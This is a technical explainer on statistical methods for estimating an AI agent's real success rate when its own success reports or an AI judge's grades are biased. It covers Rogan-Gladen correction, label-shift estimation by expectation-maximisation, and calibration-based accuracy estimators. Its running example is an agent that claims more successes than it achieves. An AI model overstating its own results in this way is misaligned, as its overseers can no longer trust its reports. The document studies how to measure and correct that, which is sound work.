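Lee and colleagues recommend using a small pilot sample to decide how many labelled successes and failures to collect. For 1,000 labels in this example, the best split is about 700 failures and 300 successes, the reverse of what the developers have. This split would reduce the margin from 7.5 points to 6.6. The developers would need to find the extra failures without selecting tasks by the agent's reports, because selecting them that way would distort the rates they want to measure.

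The divisor, sensitivity minus the false positive rate, matters more than any of this. It is known as Youden's J and measures how well the model's claims distinguish successes from failures. The next table lowers only the sensitivity, keeping the false positive rate at 30%, the true success rate at 40% and the sample sizes unchanged.

| Sensitivity | Youden's J | Expected claimed rate | 95% margin on the corrected rate |
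|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6 | 54% | ±7 points |
| 70% | 0.4 | 46% | ±11 points |
| 50% | 0.2 | 38% | ±23 points |
| 40% | 0.1 | 34% | ±45 points |

When J is 0.1, an estimate of 40% is compatible with almost any true success rate below 85%. When J is zero, the agent says it completed 30% of its tasks regardless of how many it actually completed, and the correction formula divides by zero.

Some real judges come close to that. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade answers by a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, to MMLU-Pro benchmark questions. J was 0.40 for mathematics but only 0.09 for biology, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so the biology grades may have carried no information.

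Edwards and colleagues note that the formula also works when J is negative, meaning that the sensitivity is below the false positive rate. An agent that claimed success more often when it failed than when it succeeded would still be informative, as long as its developers had measured both rates. Rogan and Gladen set a stricter condition, arguing that a procedure counts as a test only if it beats chance, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) attaches the same condition to the estimator.

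Correction can also make the estimate worse when the raw rate is already nearly right. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner showing that the corrected estimate can have a larger average squared error than the raw one. The agent's test population is an example. For 1,000 new tasks with a true success rate of 70%, the raw rate would typically be off by about 2.5 points, mostly from bias, and the corrected rate by about 3 points, nearly all from noise. At a true rate of 40%, the raw rate would be off by 14 points and the corrected rate by about 4. A developer who doesn't know the true rate can't tell in advance whether correction will help, but the possible loss in accuracy is much smaller than the possible gain.

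### Estimates below 0% or above 100%

If the agent's error rates haven't changed, its claimed rate should lie between 30% and 90%. A claimed rate outside that range produces an impossible answer. The formula would return −8% if the agent claimed to have completed 25% of its tasks, and 108% if it claimed 95%. *When Bayes goes bad* (Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) derives the same limits for antibody tests.

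Sampling error alone can push the estimate below 0% or above 100% when the true rate is close to either limit. If 5% of the deployment tasks had succeeded, the standard error would be 4.9 points, and the estimate would fall below zero about 15% of the time.

A medical example from Edwards and colleagues shows how few labels such a result can depend on. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study had found one false positive among 32 people without HIV, and a sensitivity of 94%. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from those 32 people. The estimate would have been 5.7% if none of them had tested falsely positive, and about −1% if two had.

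The false positive rate matters most when the thing being measured is rare, because nearly every case is then a negative that could be wrongly flagged. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to label online content. For rare violations, most of the uncertainty in the corrected estimate comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate, so the team bases the number of labels it buys on how many harmless items it needs to check. When the false positive rate is far below the measured prevalence, the team prefers to monitor the error rates and leave the prevalence figure uncorrected.

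The other explanation for an impossible estimate is that the old error rates no longer apply. Edwards and colleagues advise analysts who try a range of error rates to discard any that are incompatible with the observed rate. Replacing a negative estimate with zero, as some papers do, hides the sign that the error rates may no longer apply. It also makes the result look like evidence that the model completed no tasks, when it only means that the model claimed success no more often than it would if it had failed every task.

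### Correcting AI judges

Most recent uses of the formula correct the grades that a second model, the judge, gives an agent's work, rather than the agent's own reports. The arithmetic is the same, with the judge's approval replacing the agent's claim that it completed the task.

Lee and colleagues first tested their version in simulation, using 1,000 graded answers and 200 human labels and repeating each setting 10,000 times. Their 95% intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every accuracy they tried. Intervals around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few accuracies where the bias was small. They then tested it on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as labels, correction brought the average bias in six models' win rates close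 to zero. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Anyone who can label answers from the population of interest could skip the judge and average the labels. Lee and colleagues work out when using the judge is better than doing that, assuming unlimited graded answers. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. A developer with no deployment labels doesn't have the option of averaging them.

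The Rogan-Gladen estimator is attractive for deployment mainly because it can stay unbiased when the base rate changes. Lee and colleagues held the true accuracy at 50% and varied the accuracy in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. Of the estimators they compared, only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased. The simulated judge had the same error rates in both sets, so this result confirms the algebra but doesn't test whether real judges' error rates stay the same.

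Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, are much less favourable to the Rogan-Gladen estimator. They prove that, for large samples and any imperfect judge that beats chance, it has a higher variance than prediction-powered inference, which adjusts the raw rate by the average gap between grades and labels. They also compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 400 to 500 votes per pair and treating a tenth of them as labels. The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The Rogan-Gladen 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to rule out much. The best methods' intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true win rate about as often as they should.

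The two papers disagree less than it appears, because Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled answers are a random sample of the population they want to measure. The labels then give a direct estimate of the base rate, which is useful information that the Rogan-Gladen estimator does not use, since it uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors. But if the base rate has changed since the labels were collected, ignoring the old rate protects the estimate. In the running example, the agent's claimed success rate in testing was two points above its actual rate. Subtracting that gap from the 54% claimed in deployment gives 52%, which is 12 points too high if reporting behaviour has stayed fixed. Chen and colleagues leave changes in the base rate to future work.

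### Too few labels, or none of the right kind

The correction has failed in several recent studies because they didn't measure the error rates well enough. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied it separately to two versions of a system, with 48 labelled rows for each. The interval for the difference included zero, and the paper concludes that so few labels are not enough for a precise corrected figure. If a judge approves every correct answer in a small sample, its estimated sensitivity is 100%, and the standard variance formula then treats that estimate as certain. The paper avoids this with a Bayesian calculation that keeps the uncertainty, and Lee and colleagues get a similar effect by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts.

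Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined an agent that takes food and drink orders and the automatic check meant to catch its mistakes. A positive here is a defect, so sensitivity is the share of real defects that the check flags, which they put at 18% to 22%. They had not measured specificity, so they tried values from 95% to 100% and found that a flagged rate of 10% could mean a true defect rate from 29% to 56%. That range depends on the values they chose, since at a specificity of 90%, false alarms alone would account for every flag and the estimate would be zero. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the inputs don't match, because their sensitivity is a share of recurring defect patterns and the flagged rate is a share of conversations.

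In one batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that a flagged rate of zero can't put any limit on the true rate. If the check really caught a fifth of defective conversations, no flags in 100 would suggest that at most about 15% were defective. But a check that caught each defect with a probability of 20% would miss all 23 less than 1% of the time, so its sensitivity in that batch was probably much lower. The paper's explanation is that the check reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, and nobody had connected it to the language model that was scoring the conversations for quality.

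Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, used a language model to judge whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. On the film catalogue MovieLens, the judge classed between 0.6% and 2.7% of each of four models' recommendations as outside the catalogue. After correction, three of the four rates were negative. Ravikumar attributes this to having only three labels for titles outside the catalogue, and keeps the raw rates as the main result.

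The published error figures point to a different cause. They imply that the judge wrongly rejected one of the 40 labelled titles that were in the catalogue, a false alarm rate of 2.5%. Three of the four raw rates were below that, so this one mistake was enough to make their corrected values negative. The other three labels affected only the size of those values. For Amazon's toy catalogue, with 78 labels and far more missing titles, correction changed the range across the four models from 49–61% to 44–65%.

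*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits set for a task, relies less on the correction. Mechanical checks identify the clear violations, and a judge reviews the remaining runs but tends to flag too many. The benchmark corrects only the judge's part of the total and limits the result to between 0% and 100%. Its main results are the mechanical count, which is a lower bound, and the uncorrected total. It reports the corrected rate only as a sensitivity analysis because the judge's error rates come from a pilot audit.

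## Correcting every confidence score by estimating the new base rate

Correcting the share of claimed successes gives a success rate for the whole deployment set but doesn't change the individual scores. A developer deciding which tasks to check by hand also needs to know how often medium-confidence reports are correct in deployment. If the model's reporting behaviour hasn't changed, the developer can work this out from the new base rate, which can be estimated from the uncorrected scores.

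### Moving one score to a new base rate

In the odds form of Bayes' rule given earlier, the overall odds are multiplied by a ratio that prior-probability shift leaves unchanged. Dividing the deployment equation by the test equation removes that ratio:

new odds given a report = old odds given the report × (new base odds ÷ old base odds).

In the running example, the overall odds fall from 70:30 to 40:60, so every report's odds shrink to two sevenths of their old value. This turns the old 25%, 78% and 93% into the 9%, 50% and 80% found earlier.

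For a score p, an old base rate π and a new base rate π′, the same formula in probabilities is

new score = p(π′/π) / [p(π′/π) + (1 − p)(1 − π′)/(1 − π)].

Podkopaev and Ramdas give the version for any number of classes, which multiplies each class's score by the ratio of the class's new share to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

The correction applies the same multiplier to every report, but medium reports lose 28 percentage points, low ones 16 and high ones 13. The order of the scores never changes, so the correction can't help a developer decide which tasks to check first, though it can change how many are worth checking.

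### The expectation-maximisation algorithm

The formula needs the new base rate, which nobody has observed. Correct scores would supply it, because their average is the success rate, but correcting the scores requires the base rate. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker got around this in 2002 by alternating between the two. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, describe the procedure, which comes to this:

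1. Take the test data's base rate as the first guess.
2. Move every deployment score to the current guess, always starting from the original score.
3. Average the updated scores and take the average as the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Step 2 is called the "expectation" step because it replaces each missing outcome with its expected value. Step 3 is called the "maximisation" step because the average is the most likely base rate given those filled-in outcomes.

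| Round | Base rate assumed | Low | Medium | High | Average over deployment tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 25% | 78% | 93% | 58.2% |
| 2 | 58.2% | 17% | 68% | 89% | 50.6% |
| 3 | 50.6% | 13% | 61% | 86% | 46.2% |
| 4 | 46.2% | 11% | 56% | 84% | 43.7% |
| Limit | 40% | 9% | 50% | 80% | 40% |

The first round doesn't change the scores, so their average is the covariate-shift answer of 58%. The algorithm then treats the drop from 70% to 58% as a change in the base rate and lowers the scores to match, which lowers the average again. Each round closes about 40% of the remaining gap to the final estimate, and the tenth gives 40.2%. Stopping after two rounds would give 51%, which isn't the right estimate under either assumption.

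The update can also change a classifier's answers, sometimes for the worse. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to classifiers under extreme shifts, accuracy rose slightly, but average recall across the classes fell considerably. The classifiers made fewer false predictions of the rare classes but missed more real cases of them.

### What the algorithm maximises

The algorithm moves towards the maximum-likelihood base rate, which is the rate that makes the observed deployment reports most probable if reporting behaviour has stayed fixed. A rate of 40% reproduces the agent's counts exactly, so no other rate can fit better. At 58%, the same reporting behaviour would produce about 351 low, 258 medium and 391 high reports.

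If reporting behaviour is fixed, the observed counts are nearly a trillion times more probable at 40% than at 58%. Because this comparison depends on that assumption, it isn't evidence against the covariate-shift answer.

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, write the likelihood using only the scores. With two outcomes, the best π′ maximises the average, over the deployment tasks, of

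log [p(π′/π) + (1 − p)(1 − π′)/(1 − π)].

The bracket is the denominator of the score update. It is the expected ratio of a report's frequency in deployment to its frequency in testing. At π′ = 40%, this ratio is two thirds for high reports, which matches the observed fall in their share from 45% to 30%.

*Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2021) shows that with two outcomes this likelihood has a single highest point, provided at least one of the observed reports occurs at different rates among successes and failures. An agent that gave every task a score of 70% would break that condition. If those scores were calibrated in testing, the algorithm would return 70% in the first round and stay there. The likelihood would be flat, so every success rate would fit the reports equally well, even though the algorithm would appear to have converged.

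The highest point can also lie at 0% or 100%. To check for this, Tasche divides each report's frequency among successes by its frequency among failures, averages this ratio over the deployment tasks, and does the same with the ratio inverted. The estimate lies strictly between 0% and 100% if and only if both averages exceed 1. In the example, they are 2.2 and 3.4. If 75% of the deployment reports had been low, 15% medium and 10% high, the first average would be 0.93 and the estimate exactly zero. Fixed behaviour can't produce more than 70% low reports except by chance, so an estimate of zero here would be a sign that the behaviour may have changed, just as a negative result from the claims formula would be, but it would be easier to miss.

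Garg and colleagues prove that, with more than two classes, calibrated scores give a unique answer if a matrix built from the scores is invertible. Confusion-matrix inversion requires the same of the confusion matrix.

Tasche also derives how precise the estimate is in large samples, assuming unlimited labelled data:

variance = π′²(1 − π′)² / (n × variance of the corrected scores),

where n is the number of deployment tasks. For the agent's 1,000 tasks, this gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Using only its claims of success or failure would give 2.6, so the three levels add little here. A more informative score can make a large difference, though. In Tasche's numerical example, with 100 items and a true share of 20%, the standard error is 10.2 points if a random positive outscores a random negative 76% of the time, and 5.7 points if it does so 92% of the time. Errors in the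 old labels come on top of this.

### Why the scores must be calibrated first

Unlike the claims formula, the expectation-maximisation algorithm treats each score as the true chance of success in the test population, so miscalibrated scores bias its estimate of the base rate.

Garg and colleagues work out the damage for two bell curves of equal width, one for each class and equally common in testing. Their classifier looks only at which side of the midpoint a point falls on, and it always states the same confidence c in its answer. Suppose it is really right a share a of the time in testing, and the first class's share in deployment is α. Rewritten as an error in the estimated share, their result is

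estimated share − true share = (1 − 2α)(c − a)/(2c − 1).

If each curve's centre is one standard deviation from the midpoint, the classifier is right 84% of the time. If it always reports 95% confidence and the first class's share falls to 20%, the algorithm estimates that share as 27%, however much data it has. At 70% confidence, the formula would give −1%, and the algorithm would return zero.

In this example the error is zero when the classes remain equally common, so a developer who tested the algorithm on fresh data with an unchanged base rate would not detect it. The error grows in proportion to the shift, and the correction is needed most when the shift is large.

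The algorithm is guaranteed to estimate the class shares correctly only if the classifier's whole set of scores is calibrated jointly. Many calibration checks look only at the model's confidence in its chosen answer. A second example from Garg and colleagues has three classes and six equally common kinds of input. The classifier always gives its chosen class 70%, and it is right 70% of the time overall. Its scores for each class are also calibrated when checked separately. But its accuracy ranges from 60% to 80% across the six kinds of input, depending on how it divides the other 30%. When the class shares move from one third each to 80%, 10% and 10%, the algorithm estimates them as about 84%, 8% and 8%, even with unlimited data.

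Podkopaev and Ramdas note that when the only outcomes are success and failure, checking each class separately is equivalent to checking the scores jointly. Checking only the chosen answer's score can miss errors, because an agent that is 75% sure of success gets the same score as one that is 75% sure of failure. If there were equal numbers of both reports, and the success predictions were right 60% of the time and the failure predictions 90%, the combined accuracy would be 75%, which matches the score and hides both errors. Developers should therefore check the stated probability of success.

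### Bias-corrected temperature scaling

The usual repair for an overconfident neural network is temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of every score by one number, the temperature, and rescales the results. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar proposed adding a separate constant for each class, and called the result bias-corrected temperature scaling. For a score x_j given to class j, Garg and colleagues write the corrected score as

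exp(log x_j / T + b_j) / Σ_i exp(log x_i / T + b_i).

Developers choose the temperature T and the constants b to fit the labelled test data. With two outcomes, this amounts to

corrected log-odds = stated log-odds / T + b.

Without b, a score of 50% stays at 50% at any temperature, because its log-odds are zero. Temperature scaling can move other scores toward or away from 50%, but it can't correct a general tendency to overstate success.

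Suppose the agent had stated 40%, 85% and 97% for its three levels, with the same outcomes as before. A temperature that turned the 40% into the correct 25% would turn the 85% into 99%. This table shows what the algorithm returns after each repair, fitted to the 1,000 test tasks:

| Scores used | Low | Medium | High | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 40% | 85% | 97% | 63% |
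| After temperature scaling | 42% | 80% | 94% | 57% |
| After bias-corrected scaling | 26% | 75% | 94% | 40% |
| Measured test success rates | 25% | 78% | 93% | 40% |

These estimates use the true success rate in testing, 70%, as the old base rate. Zhang and colleagues report that Alexandari and colleagues got better results by using the model's average score on the labelled data instead. That average is 78% for the uncorrected agent, and using it would lower the first estimate from 63% to 48%. But in their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues got better results by counting labels when the classifier was uncalibrated. Once the scores are calibrated, the two figures are equal, so either can be used.

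Zhang and colleagues also measured how much each repair helps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They resampled the photographs to create extreme shifts and used 2,500 labelled images for calibration. They then measured the mean squared error in the ratio of new to old class shares, given here in thousandths. Expectation-maximisation had an error of 14.1 with raw scores, 9.5 after temperature scaling and 3.2 after bias correction. With the same three sets of scores, a regularised form of confusion-matrix inversion had errors of 5.3, 5.0 and 4.7. Expectation-maximisation was clearly worse than matrix inversion with raw scores, but better after bias correction. With 4,000 labelled images, both methods had an error of 2.8.

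Garg and colleagues attribute most of maximum likelihood's advantage over confusion-matrix inversion to the detail in the scores. Replacing each score with the success rate for the model's verdict is a coarse form of calibration. For the agent, every claimed success gets a score of 87.5% and every reported failure gets 25%. The algorithm then returns 40%, the same as the claims formula. In their experiments, maximum likelihood with such coarse scores did about as well as confusion-matrix inversion, while finer scores cut the mean squared error by a factor of two to ten.

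All these experiments resample images within each class, which makes the anchoring assumption true by design, so they don't test whether it holds in practice.

### Estimating the calibration error without new labels

A developer may want to know how far off the old scores are before replacing them. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) estimates this by reweighting the old labelled data.

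The correction starts with the share of all test tasks that received a given score and succeeded, and multiplies it by the ratio of the new overall success rate to the old one. The result is the expected share of all deployment tasks that receive that score and succeed. Dividing this by the observed share of deployment tasks with that score gives the new success rate for that score.

The agent reported medium confidence and succeeded on 21% of test tasks. Multiplying by 40/70 gives 12% of deployment tasks. Medium reports make up 24% of deployment, so half of them should succeed, and the old score of 78% is 28 points too high. Averaging the gaps over all deployment tasks gives the 18-point calibration error found earlier. Popordanoska and colleagues use a root-mean-square version in their experiments, which would be 19 points here.

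This calculation takes the frequency of each report directly from the deployment data, so its result can exceed 100%. If 20% of the deployment reports had been high and the estimated success rate were still 40%, the formula would put the success rate of high reports at 120%. A small excess could be sampling error, but a large one would suggest that reporting behaviour had changed.

Errors in the estimated base rate also affect the method's results. Popordanoska and colleagues tested it on image classifiers of several sizes and found its estimates reliable, but they were more accurate when it used the true class shares instead of estimated ones. On a 100-class problem, regularised confusion-matrix inversion estimated the shares better than three other methods, including expectation-maximisation with bias-corrected scaling. Neither approach is therefore best for every purpose, even when the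 assumption holds.

### What binning can guarantee

Expectation-maximisation needs calibrated scores, but fitting a temperature and a few constants doesn't guarantee calibration. Podkopaev and Ramdas call this gap between theory and practice "somewhat circular". Their method sorts the scores into bins, measures the success rate in each bin on the test data, and adjusts those rates for the new base rate with the odds update. The agent's three levels are already bins, so the method gives the same 9%, 50% and 80%.

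In exchange for the lost detail, they can bound the error without assuming anything about the shape of the scores. The error in a bin's corrected probabilities, added up over the classes, is at most

2κ × (error in the bin's test probabilities) + 2 × (largest error in the class ratios) / (smallest nonzero class ratio).

A class ratio is a class's new share divided by its old share, and κ is the largest ratio divided by the smallest nonzero one. In the example, the ratio is 0.57 for successes and 2 for failures, so κ is 3.5. Errors in the measured test rates could therefore grow up to sevenfold. If the base rate had not changed, κ would be 1, and the guarantee weakens as the shift grows.

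For an agent with 1,000 labelled tasks, the bound is too loose to use. Podkopaev and Ramdas's companion result for the test data guarantees the medium success rate to within about 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence for all three levels together. Multiplying that by seven gives 70 points. Reducing this part of the bound to five points would take more than 50,000 labelled tasks in each bin.

Actual errors are usually much smaller than the bound allows. The standard error found earlier for the corrected claim rate was 3.8 points. If the estimated base rate were too high by that much, the second part of the bound would allow an error of 22 points in each corrected score, but the medium score would move only from 50% to 54%. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's two-cloud simulation, binned scores corrected with estimated class ratios were almost as well calibrated as those corrected with the true ratios.

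### Newer estimators

Three recent papers address weaknesses in these methods: a few foreign items in the deployment data, noisy error rates when there are many classes, and the need for well-calibrated scores.

In *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, Lecestre (2026) set out to build an estimator that tolerates contaminated data and proved that the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate already belongs to the robust family, so the paper's new result is a guarantee for the existing method. Up to constants, the squared error is at most the share of contaminated tasks plus a sampling term, and the sampling term is about 1.2% for 1,000 tasks and two outcomes. If the share of contaminated tasks is much smaller than that, the guarantee is almost unchanged. But some constants in the proof run into the millions, so the bound doesn't provide a usable margin of error.

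The guarantee also covers only the success rate on the ordinary tasks. Suppose 5% of the agent's deployment tasks were of a new kind that it always marked high and always failed. The estimate would rise from 40% to 45%, while the true overall rate would fall to 38%.

With 100 classes, developers may have too few labelled examples of each for plain confusion-matrix inversion to be reliable. *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) modifies the method by linking similar classes in a graph, so that "car" shares more information with "bus" than with "daisy". A Bayesian model then estimates the matrix and the new class shares together, and gives an interval for each share. The bias from a wrong graph shrinks as the data grow.

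Kimura reports much lower errors than those of four older methods, but at least one comparison figure must be wrong. The paper lists an error of 2.10 for expectation-maximisation on a 100-class problem, but the measure can't exceed 2. An agent's successes and failures would give the graph only two classes to link, but the intervals would still be useful because they include the uncertainty in the old error rates.

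Zhang and colleagues' own method, incremental prior updating, replaces the repeated averaging with a running count. It first counts how many of the most confidently predicted items fall into each class. It then works through the rest from most to least confident, adjusting each item's scores to the class shares counted so far and adding the item's most likely class to the count. Finally, it adjusts every item's scores to the resulting shares and counts the classes again.

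The method counts only the most likely class, so that class must be right after the update, but the probabilities need not be exact. In the CIFAR-10 test with bias-corrected scores, it reduced the error from 3.2 to 2.1 thousandths. But it still needed calibration. With raw scores, its error remained more than twice that of regularised confusion-matrix inversion, at 12.6 thousandths.

The method also assumes that the classifier is accurate and that its confident predictions are nearly all correct, which isn't true of the agent in the running example. Zhang and colleagues set the confidence threshold using the lowest recall of any class. For this agent that is 70%, which puts the threshold at the 700th most confident prediction. That prediction is a low report, and all low reports have the same score, so every task counts as confident. The first count is 540 successes and 460 failures. After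 the scores are updated to that base rate, medium reports are at 64% and still count as successes. The method therefore returns 54%, the agent's uncorrected claim rate.

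## Estimating accuracy when scores keep their meaning

If each score still means what it did during testing, the first round of the expectation-maximisation algorithm gave the correct estimate, 58%, and every later round made the estimate worse.

Several methods rely on that assumption or on something close to it. Most papers on these methods are about estimating a classifier's accuracy. An agent's success rate is the same kind of quantity, and the agent's stated chance of success corresponds to the classifier's confidence in its answer.

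### Average confidence

The simplest estimate is the average of the scores on the new tasks. If r is the true deployment success rate after each report, the agent's average confidence differs from its true success rate by

0.46 × [25% − r(low)] + 0.24 × [78% − r(medium)] + 0.30 × [93% − r(high)].

The estimate is right exactly when this sum is zero. That requires only average calibration, which is weaker than calibration at every score.

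Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove that average confidence is unbiased if the scores are fully calibrated in deployment, and that it approaches the true accuracy as cases accumulate. Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, show that when calibration is imperfect, the error in estimated accuracy can't exceed the expected calibration error. The agent reaches that limit if its true success rate is 40%. Its scores are then too high at all three levels, so the errors don't cancel and the estimate is off by the full 18 points.

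Both results assume that the model is calibrated in deployment, which developers can't check without new labels. They can only calibrate it on the old data and hope the calibration carries over. Even that helps a good deal. In the 2022 experiments by Garg and colleagues, an image classifier's average confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 18 points on new versions of the ImageNet photo collection. Temperature scaling fitted to the old data reduced that gap to 6 points.

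Kivimäki and colleagues also derive an interval for the estimate. They treat each task as a coin flip with its own probability of success, so the number of successes follows a Poisson binomial distribution. For the agent's 1,000 deployment tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 61%. With only 100 tasks in the same proportions, it would extend 7.5 percentage points either side of the estimate. In a simulation with scores that were calibrated by construction, these intervals contained the actual accuracy about 95% of the time.

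The interval covers only chance variation in the outcomes. Adding the uncertainty in the old success rates widens the agent's margin from 2.4 points to about 3.6. That is still half the margin on the 40% estimate, because this method never divides by the difference between sensitivity and the false positive rate. But the narrow interval isn't evidence against the 40% estimate, because the calculation assumes the scores are calibrated in deployment.

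### Reweighting the old tasks

In the earlier example, the tasks behind the agent's medium reports went from 60% bug fixes and 40% database migrations to the reverse, and their success rate fell from 78% to 72%. Average confidence would not reflect this change.

Importance weighting can catch it. Each old labelled task gets a weight equal to how common such tasks are in deployment divided by how common they were in testing. Here that is 40/60 for bug fixes, which succeed 90% of the time, and 60/40 for migrations, which succeed 60% of the time. The weighted success rate is

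0.60 × (40/60) × 90% + 0.40 × (60/40) × 60% = 72%.

Real tasks differ in too many ways to sort into two types. Białek and colleagues use a common solution, which is to train a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. The weight for an old input is then

(number of old inputs ÷ number of new inputs) × (chance that it is new ÷ chance that it is old).

With equal numbers of old and new tasks, a migration that the classifier rates 60% likely to be new gets a weight of 1.5, as before. If the classifier sees only the agent's scores, the weighted estimate is again 58%. Importance weighting therefore gives a better estimate than average confidence only if it uses information about the tasks that the scores leave out.

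The method fails for new tasks that have no old counterpart, because there are no outcomes to reweight. Rescaling the remaining weights to add up to the right total would hide the problem by treating unfamiliar tasks as if they succeeded as often as familiar ones.

Having very few counterparts is almost as bad. Suppose 3 of the 270 medium-report tasks in testing were of a kind that makes up 30% of such tasks in deployment. Each of those 3 would get a weight of 27, while the others would get about 0.7. The weighted average would be about as noisy as a plain average of 31 tasks, by the standard formula for effective sample size.

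### Recalibrating to the new inputs first

Białek and colleagues combine the two ideas in a method they call Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation, or PAPE. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the importance weights by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones.
2. Fit a curve from score to success rate on the old labelled data, counting each case according to its weight.
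3. Use the curve to replace the scores on the new data.
4. Average the new scores, or use them to calculate the expected value of another performance measure.

For the agent, step 2 would change the meaning of a medium report from 78% to 72%. If the other two levels kept their old meanings, the estimated success rate would fall from 58% to 57%.

PAPE depends less on accurate weights than importance weighting does. If the second classifier learned nothing and gave every old task a weight of 1, importance weighting would return the old success rate of 70%. PAPE would return 58%, because it takes the mix of scores directly from deployment and uses the weights only to estimate how often tasks with each score succeed.

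The last step can also be used to estimate how often the agent's verdicts on its own work are right. If its scores have kept their meaning, 75% of its reported failures are correct, as are 78% of its medium claims and 93% of its high claims. Overall, its verdicts would then be right 81% of the time, compared with 84% in testing and 78% under the alternative assumption that its reporting behaviour has stayed fixed.

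The proof in the PAPE paper requires the chance of each outcome given the inputs to stay fixed, which contradicts the abstract's claim that PAPE needs no assumptions about the nature of the shift. PAPE estimates how the inputs changed without help from the user, but it can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to the outcomes. It still has the problem of new inputs with no counterpart in the old data.

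### Average thresholded confidence

The method that Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, average thresholded confidence, doesn't treat scores as probabilities at all. It has three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on the old labelled data.
2. Find the score cut-off that puts the same share of old cases above it.
3. Report the share of new cases above that cut-off as the new accuracy.

The agent succeeded on 70% of its test tasks. The nearest available cut-off, between low and medium, has 72% of test tasks above it. In deployment, 54% of tasks are above it, so the estimated success rate is 54%, which is also the share of tasks the agent claimed as successes.

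The method counts some failures above the cut-off as successes and misses some successes below it. Moving from old data to new relies on an unstated assumption, because the estimate is right only if these two groups are the same size in deployment.

| | Failures above the cut-off | Successes below it | Estimate minus true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | 90 | 70 | +2 points |
| Deployment, if scores keep their meaning | 73 | 115 | −4 points |
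| Deployment, if reporting behaviour stays fixed | 180 | 40 | +14 points |

Neither of the usual assumptions keeps the groups equal. If scores keep their meaning but low ones become more common, more successes fall below the cut-off and thresholded confidence underestimates accuracy. Kivimäki and colleagues found this in a simulation that gradually moved calibrated scores from a population with 89.7% accuracy to one with 83.8%. Average confidence remained accurate throughout, while thresholded confidence fell increasingly far below the true accuracy.

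Garg and colleagues describe an artificial case in which confident errors and hesitant right answers stay balanced. Each input has a reliable feature, with values spread evenly over a range, and a misleading feature that usually agrees with the right answer. A classifier that relies partly on the misleading feature makes mistakes when the two conflict and the reliable one is weak. If conflicts become more common in deployment, confident errors and hesitant right answers grow in the same proportion, so the old cut-off still estimates accuracy correctly. But if the reliable feature's range shrinks, the method can overestimate accuracy, because some hesitant right answers disappear while the confident errors remain.

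In early tests of the method, Garg and colleagues reported estimates two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods across image and text datasets. On the new versions of ImageNet, the average error after temperature scaling was 0.8 points, compared with 5.8 for the best alternative. The gains were smaller on Amazon reviews, where the error was 1.6 points compared with 2.3, and on a dataset called RxRx1, where it was 4.5 compared with 4.8.

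Estimation errors were much larger when the test data contained new subtypes of known classes, such as dog breeds that were missing from the training data. On four such datasets, thresholded confidence missed the true accuracy by 7 to 18 percentage points on average, while the other methods missed it by 21 to 32.

### Difference of confidences

If a model was overconfident in testing, it will probably be overconfident in deployment too. Difference of confidences, which Guillory and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses this regularity. In its simplest form, it subtracts the drop in average confidence from the old accuracy:

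new accuracy = old accuracy − (old average confidence − new average confidence).

This method assumes that the gap between average confidence and accuracy stays the same. If the scores were calibrated in testing, the gap was zero, and the method gives the same estimate as average confidence. The two estimates differ for the overconfident version of the agent, which stated 40%, 85% and 97% for its three levels. Its average confidence fell 10 points, from 78% in testing to 68% in deployment, so the method estimates its accuracy at 10 points below its test accuracy, or 60%.

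| Method | Agent calibrated in testing | Agent overconfident in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, as stated | 58% | 68% |
| Difference of confidences | 58% | 60% |
| Average confidence, recalibrated on the test data | 58% | 58% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 54% | 54% |

Thresholded confidence gives the same answer for both agents because it uses only the order of the scores.

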